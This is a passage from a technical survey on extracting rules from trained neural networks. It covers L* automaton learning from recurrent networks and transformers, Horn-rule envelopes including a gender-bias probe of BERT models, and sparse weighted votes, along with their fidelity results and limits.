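A hidden layer needs a joint table that keeps a separate running total for each unit, and its size is n times the product of the units' thresholds. With n = 50 features and thresholds of 200, two hidden units need 2 million entries and five need 1.6 × 10^13. With six, the table has more entries than there are possible inputs. Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable, because Liu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network ever outputs 1 is NP-hard even with two hidden units, if the weights can be very large.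 In their proof, one unit is on when a chosen subset of given numbers adds up to at least b, and the other when it adds up to at least b + 1. The network outputs 1 when only the first unit is on, so deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether any subset adds up to exactly b.

The table can reveal outputs that random sampling would miss. Liu and colleagues built a network that outputs 1 only when 20 features are all true. Their method gave the correct probability, about one in a million, while 100 runs of 100 random inputs each never produced a 1. However, such rare outputs hardly affect fidelity, and an extractor can estimate the probabilities of common ones by sampling, regardless of the number of hidden units. The calculation is exact only for threshold units and independent features. The networks in these experiments had smooth units, which Liu and colleagues converted to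 threshold units with rounded weights. In one case this changed a probability from 0.893 to 0.883. They leave open how much dependence between features would distort the results.

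## Choosing a rule language that can be learned efficiently

If an extractor keeps failing to find a small, faithful decision tree, it may need a different rule language. Finding the smallest decision tree is NP-hard even with queries, but a learner can recover any target in polynomial time in some other rule languages, the best known being finite automata.

### Learning an automaton with L*

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol determines its next state, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string. Some functions are far simpler as automata than as trees. The parity of 20 features needs a tree with about a million leaves, but an automaton that reads the features in order needs only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far".

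In 1987 Angluin published L*, an algorithm that uses membership and equivalence queries to learn the smallest automaton for a language (a set of strings). It relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) summarises. Two strings u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the language contains both uw and vw or neither. The smallest automaton has exactly one state for each group of equivalent strings, so L* can show that u and v need different states by finding one w for which the language contains only one of uw and vw.

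*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), a paper on learning from robot movements, illustrates the first round of L* with the language of strings that have an even number of a's and an even number of b's. L* starts with the empty string, which is in the language, and queries a and b, which are not. Its only state so far is accepting, so it adds a rejecting state, reached by a, and queries aa (in the language) and ab (not in it). Every one-letter extension now appears to match a known state, so L* proposes a two-state automaton. Either letter leads from the start state to the rejecting state, and from there a leads back to the start and b changes nothing.

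This automaton wrongly rejects bb. The counterexample shows that a and b need different states, because bb is in the language and ab is not. L* adds a state for b, but the resulting three-state automaton wrongly accepts aba, which shows that a and ab also need different states. The third proposal, with four states, is correct. The table shows how the continuations distinguish the states, with 1 for strings in the language.

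| State reached by | Nothing added | b added | a added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty string | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This run takes three equivalence queries and 19 membership queries. In general, every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a target with k states needs at most k equivalence queries. The number of membership queries is polynomial in k, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

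Learning the smallest automaton efficiently requires queries, because finding the smallest one that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard, as it is for trees. The smallest automaton for a given language is unique, and a learner can use queries to identify its states one by one. A function, however, can have several smallest trees, and no comparable series of queries shows which feature a tree should test first.

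### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network also reads a string one symbol at a time, updating a list of numbers called its state vector. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L* to extract automata from such networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They answered membership queries by running the network. They could have tested random strings to answer equivalence queries, but this may take a long time to reveal a difference when the automaton and the network are nearly the same.

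Their method instead divides the network's state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. It then explores this rough automaton and L*'s proposal in parallel, starting with the shortest strings. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

- The network and the proposal classify a string differently. That string is a counterexample, and L* continues from it.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposal. Some continuation must separate those two states, so the method adds it to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network contradicts the proposal, L* receives a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the method splits it in two.

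The method starts with a single region and makes its first split much finer than the later ones to avoid accepting a tiny automaton too soon. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, but finding none does not prove equivalence, because the rough automaton may miss some of the network's behaviour.

Weiss and colleagues trained networks on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1, and the method recovered every grammar in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata of several sizes. With each extraction limited to 30 seconds, the method recovered the exact target language for 36 of them. In one group of networks with 100 hidden units per layer, trained on ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.9 per cent of random strings at every length tested, up to 1,000 symbols.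 An older method that split each dimension of the state vector in half often produced more than 60,000 states and still had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

They compared their equivalence check with random sampling on two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. No finite automaton can recognise this language at every nesting depth, but each counterexample allowed L* to learn one more level. Within 400 seconds, L* with their check produced automata that were correct to depth eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. With random sampling, the automata were correct only to depths two and three, and agreed with the networks on 87.1 and 94.2 per cent of the strings.

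The difficulty came from the sampler's distribution. It drew each symbol uniformly from 28, so the chance that a six-symbol string was "((()))" was about one in 480 million. More than half of the training strings were balanced, with depths up to 11. A sampler that drew from the same source as the training strings would have found deeper examples quickly, and its guarantee would have covered the distribution used to measure fidelity.

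The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, but within seconds the extraction found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". The method never found a good automaton for this network. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. L* is designed for targets that match an automaton exactly, so each small irregularity in a network can add states.

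### Automata from transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, do not update a state vector symbol by symbol. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) therefore divided up the activations just before the output step to extract Moore machines, which are automata with a label at every state instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their transformers had one layer and learned from 10,000 strings of 32 symbols. The table gives results for the last ten positions of new 100-symbol strings, averaged over three runs.

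| Language | Transformer accuracy (%) | Machine's agreement with transformer (%) | Runs that recovered the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones | 100 | 100 | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 2 | 100 | 100 | 3 of 3 |
| Moves along two squares | 100 | 100 | 3 of 3 |
| Moves along three squares | 95.0 | 95.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with a one | 65.0 | 65.0 | 2 of 3 |
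| Odd number of ones | 45.8 | 49.6 | 2 of 3 |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method finds a small, faithful machine when the transformer has learned its language well. When it has not, the method can return a machine that disagrees with the transformer, as the last row shows. The transformers for parity made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, yet two of the three extractions ended within a quarter of a second with the correct parity machine. The equivalence check had explored only short strings, on which the transformers were right. A few dozen random strings of 100 symbols would have revealed the disagreement. An extractor could use the search through regions to find rare counterexamples, then test the result on a random sample of the strings that matter.

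Agreement on the last ten positions can also be misleading. For depth-2 brackets, this agreement was perfect, but the machine and the transformer first disagreed after 45 symbols on average.

The extracted machines were more informative when the transformers learned only from valid strings. For the "only ones" language, the transformers had zero accuracy on the new strings, but the extracted machines matched the transformers' outputs completely. The machines lacked the state for strings that had already broken the rule, and such strings never appeared in the transformers' training.

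*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) trains a recurrent model to imitate the transformer, then applies L* to the recurrent model. By Boix-Adserà's result on chained distillation, the fidelity errors of the two steps can add up, and searching for counterexamples in the recurrent model cannot detect where it differs from the transformer.

A language model gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), so several extractors use automata that do the same. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) recovered small automata of this kind from recurrent networks that had learned them. But on natural language, n-grams, which predict the next symbol from the last few, performed much better than the extracted automata. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) infers next-token probabilities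 from the probabilities of whole strings, which suits models that report only whole-string probabilities.

*Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) applied query learning to GPT-2 while restricting the text the model could generate. The restrictions give some tokens a probability of zero, so the method needs a modified definition of when two strings are equivalent. Some restriction is hard to avoid, because an automaton needs a transition from every state for every token. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an automaton with ten states would need about 500,000 transitions.

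Published fidelity figures are hard to find, even in 2025 and 2026, for automata that query learners have extracted from large language models. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) covers a similar subject but uses no queries. It builds small automata in a few milliseconds from recorded sequences of language-model agents' steps, and uses them to predict the next step and whether a run will fail. These tests measure prediction on recorded behaviour, not how often an automaton and a model agree on inputs the extractor chooses.

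### Horn rules

Horn rules can also be learned exactly and have a simple form, for inputs made up of features. The condition of a Horn rule is an AND of features without negations, and its conclusion is either a single feature or a contradiction. Examples are "if horse and wings, then pegasus" and "nurse and male → contradiction", which rules out any input where both are true. A set of Horn rules describes a source model if the model outputs 1 on exactly those inputs that obey all the rules.

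Angluin, Frazier and Pitt showed in 1992 how to learn such a set in polynomial time from membership and equivalence queries. Suppose the only rule is "if a and b, then c", and the learner receives two inputs that break it, one with only a, b and d true and the other with only a, b and e true. The learner then queries the input with only the shared features, a and b, true. This input also breaks the rule, so the learner drops d and e from the condition. Inputs that obey the rules then help the learner find the right conclusion.

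This works because Horn rules are closed under intersection, which means that if two inputs satisfy the rules, so does the input whose true features are those they share. Craven's five-feature network lacks this property, since it outputs 1 when only x1 and x2 are true and when only x1 and x3 are true, but 0 when only x1 is true. With such a model, the 1992 algorithm may receive the same counterexample repeatedly and never find a Horn rule that excludes it.

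Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, therefore aim for the closest Horn approximation that never excludes an input on which the model outputs 1. They call it the Horn envelope. For Craven's network it consists of three rules:

- x1 is true.
- If x5, then x2.
- If x5, then x3.

The network also requires x2 or x3 to be true, which no Horn rule can express. The envelope is wrong on only two of the 32 inputs, so its fidelity is about 94 per cent.

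Their algorithm stores inputs like the one with only x1 true and excludes each with a special non-Horn rule, which it leaves out of the final result. If there are k such inputs, n features and r rules in the envelope (counting rules with the same condition once), it makes at most (2n + 1)(r + k) equivalence queries. The algorithm is efficient when k is small, but k can be enormous even for a simple function. For the majority function on 51 features, k is 2^50, and the envelope contains no rules, so it always outputs 1 and has a fidelity of 50 per cent on uniform inputs. Describing the inputs with output 0 instead produces an exact Horn set, but with about 2.5 × 10^14 rules. Blum and colleagues prove that learning envelopes in polynomial time is at least as hard as learning arbitrary ANDs of ORs, a problem for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

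### Horn rules for liver cancer and for language models

In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, Persia and Ozaki (2022) tested a related Horn learner on records of 165 liver-cancer patients, with about a tenth of the values missing. They converted the 49 features and the outcome to 102 yes/no variables, then added a variable for the negation of each because Horn rules cannot contain negations.

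Persia and Ozaki turned the patient records into Horn rules, then trained the network on random inputs labelled by whether they obeyed these target rules. They compared the rules extracted from the network with an incremental decision tree, which also learned from the network and was updated as new examples arrived. Both extractors drew random inputs, labelled them with the network and looked for disagreements.

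| Comparison | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Network and target rules | 6.0 |
| Extracted Horn rules and network | 5.8 |
| Extracted Horn rules and target rules | 9.2 |
| Decision tree and target rules | 8.4 |

The Horn rules had a fidelity of 94.2 per cent. Persia and Ozaki do not report the tree's fidelity, and their other figures only place it between 85.6 and 97.6 per cent, so we cannot tell which extractor imitated the network better. The tree was slightly closer to the target rules, even though the target was a Horn set. The Horn learner's clear advantage was speed, as it took about 60 hours and the tree learner took about 120.

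Persia and Ozaki could not draw the sample that the finite-class bound requires for all Horn sets over 204 variables, so they used a smaller one of roughly 70,800/ε inputs. They did not need that bound, because Angluin's test, with fresh inputs for each check, needs only about 1,450 inputs for the hundredth proposal when ε = δ = 0.05. The extracted rules lack a PAC guarantee at that level because the learner reached its limit of 100 equivalence queries while its rules still disagreed with the network on more than 5 per cent of inputs, rather than because the sample was too small.

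Blum and colleagues applied their approach to four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in missing words. Each input specified a period of birth, a continent, an occupation and a gender. The program turned the first three into a sentence with a missing pronoun and checked whether the model's prediction of "he" or "she" matched the gender. With a limit of 200 equivalence queries, five rules appeared in all ten runs on every model. The rules were that priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers are not female and that nurses are not male.

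These rules are short and expose a clear bias, but Ozaki and colleagues note that they have no PAC guarantee because the number of equivalence queries was limited. A single run with that limit took 12 to 16 hours. At most 660 sentences were possible, since there were five periods, nine continents and ten occupations, and each attribute could also be missing. Labelling all of them would have given the exact fidelity of any rule set. Query learning would have an advantage with more attributes, when there are too many combinations to label them all.

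### Small weighted votes

Horn rules and trees both handle the majority function badly, but a perceptron, a single threshold unit that takes a weighted vote, expresses it easily. Craven and Jeff Jackson developed BBP (boosting-based perceptron), a learner that builds perceptrons with few connections. It uses AdaBoost, which combines weak hypotheses into a weighted vote, and the proof that it works follows from the form of the target.

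Suppose the target is a majority vote with W votes in total, where W is odd and a feature may have several votes. The averaging argument for the majority function applies here too, with votes in place of features. The weak-hypothesis assumption therefore holds with γ = 1/(2W), and AdaBoost's bound becomes

2W² ln(1/ε)

rounds to reach error ε on the examples. For trees, the same advantage gives a bound that is exponential in W.

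Craven's five-feature network can be written as a vote of this kind with W = 7, by adding two votes for "always 0" to the five used to show that its advantage is 0.1. For ε = 0.05, the bound is 294 rounds, but the final vote has at most six weights, one for each feature and one for a constant. AdaBoost keeps choosing from the same voters, and the weights of a repeated voter can be added together. For the majority of 51 features, the bound is about 15,600 rounds, but the vote has at most 51 weights.

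The voters can also be ANDs of a few features, which lets the vote represent more complicated functions. With 50 features and ANDs of up to two conditions, each round compares 5,000 possible voters. The number grows roughly as n^k for ANDs of up to k conditions, so k has to stay small.

Craven reports that BBP had good predictive accuracy in various problem domains and produced simple models, with simplicity measured by the number of features and weights used. BBP learned directly from the training data, so these experiments measured accuracy, not fidelity to a source model. To use BBP for extraction, one would first have the source model label the examples. The proof would then apply if the source model were close to a small vote, but nobody has shown that this holds for trained networks in general.

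### Whether learnable rules are readable

A language that is easy to learn can still produce rules that are hard to read. The Horn rules for liver cancer had around 40 conditions each, because the target rules came from whole patient records. The 134-state automaton for email addresses had an alphabet of 38 symbols, so a complete diagram would need 5,092 arrows. Bshouty's circuits can also be hard to read. A weighted vote fits on one line when all the weights are equal, but with 51 unequal weights, a reader has to do the sum to see the effect of changing one.

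A large automaton from L* is at least informative. Each automaton L* proposes is the smallest for the language it accepts, and Weiss and colleagues point out that concrete inputs to the network justify every state. If L* proposes an automaton with 134 states, no automaton with fewer can match the network exactly. A large tree from a greedy learner doesn't rule out a small one, because the learner may have missed it.

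L* keeps adding states as long as it receives counterexamples, even if such inputs are rare. A reader may be content with a ten-state automaton that is right 95 per cent of the time, but L* is not designed to find one. One remedy is to save every automaton it proposes and measure its fidelity on a separate sample, as TREPAN does with its sequence of trees. On balanced parentheses, successive proposals were correct to increasing depths of nesting, so a user could have stopped while the automaton was still readable. On the email network, even the 134-state proposal was little better than guessing.
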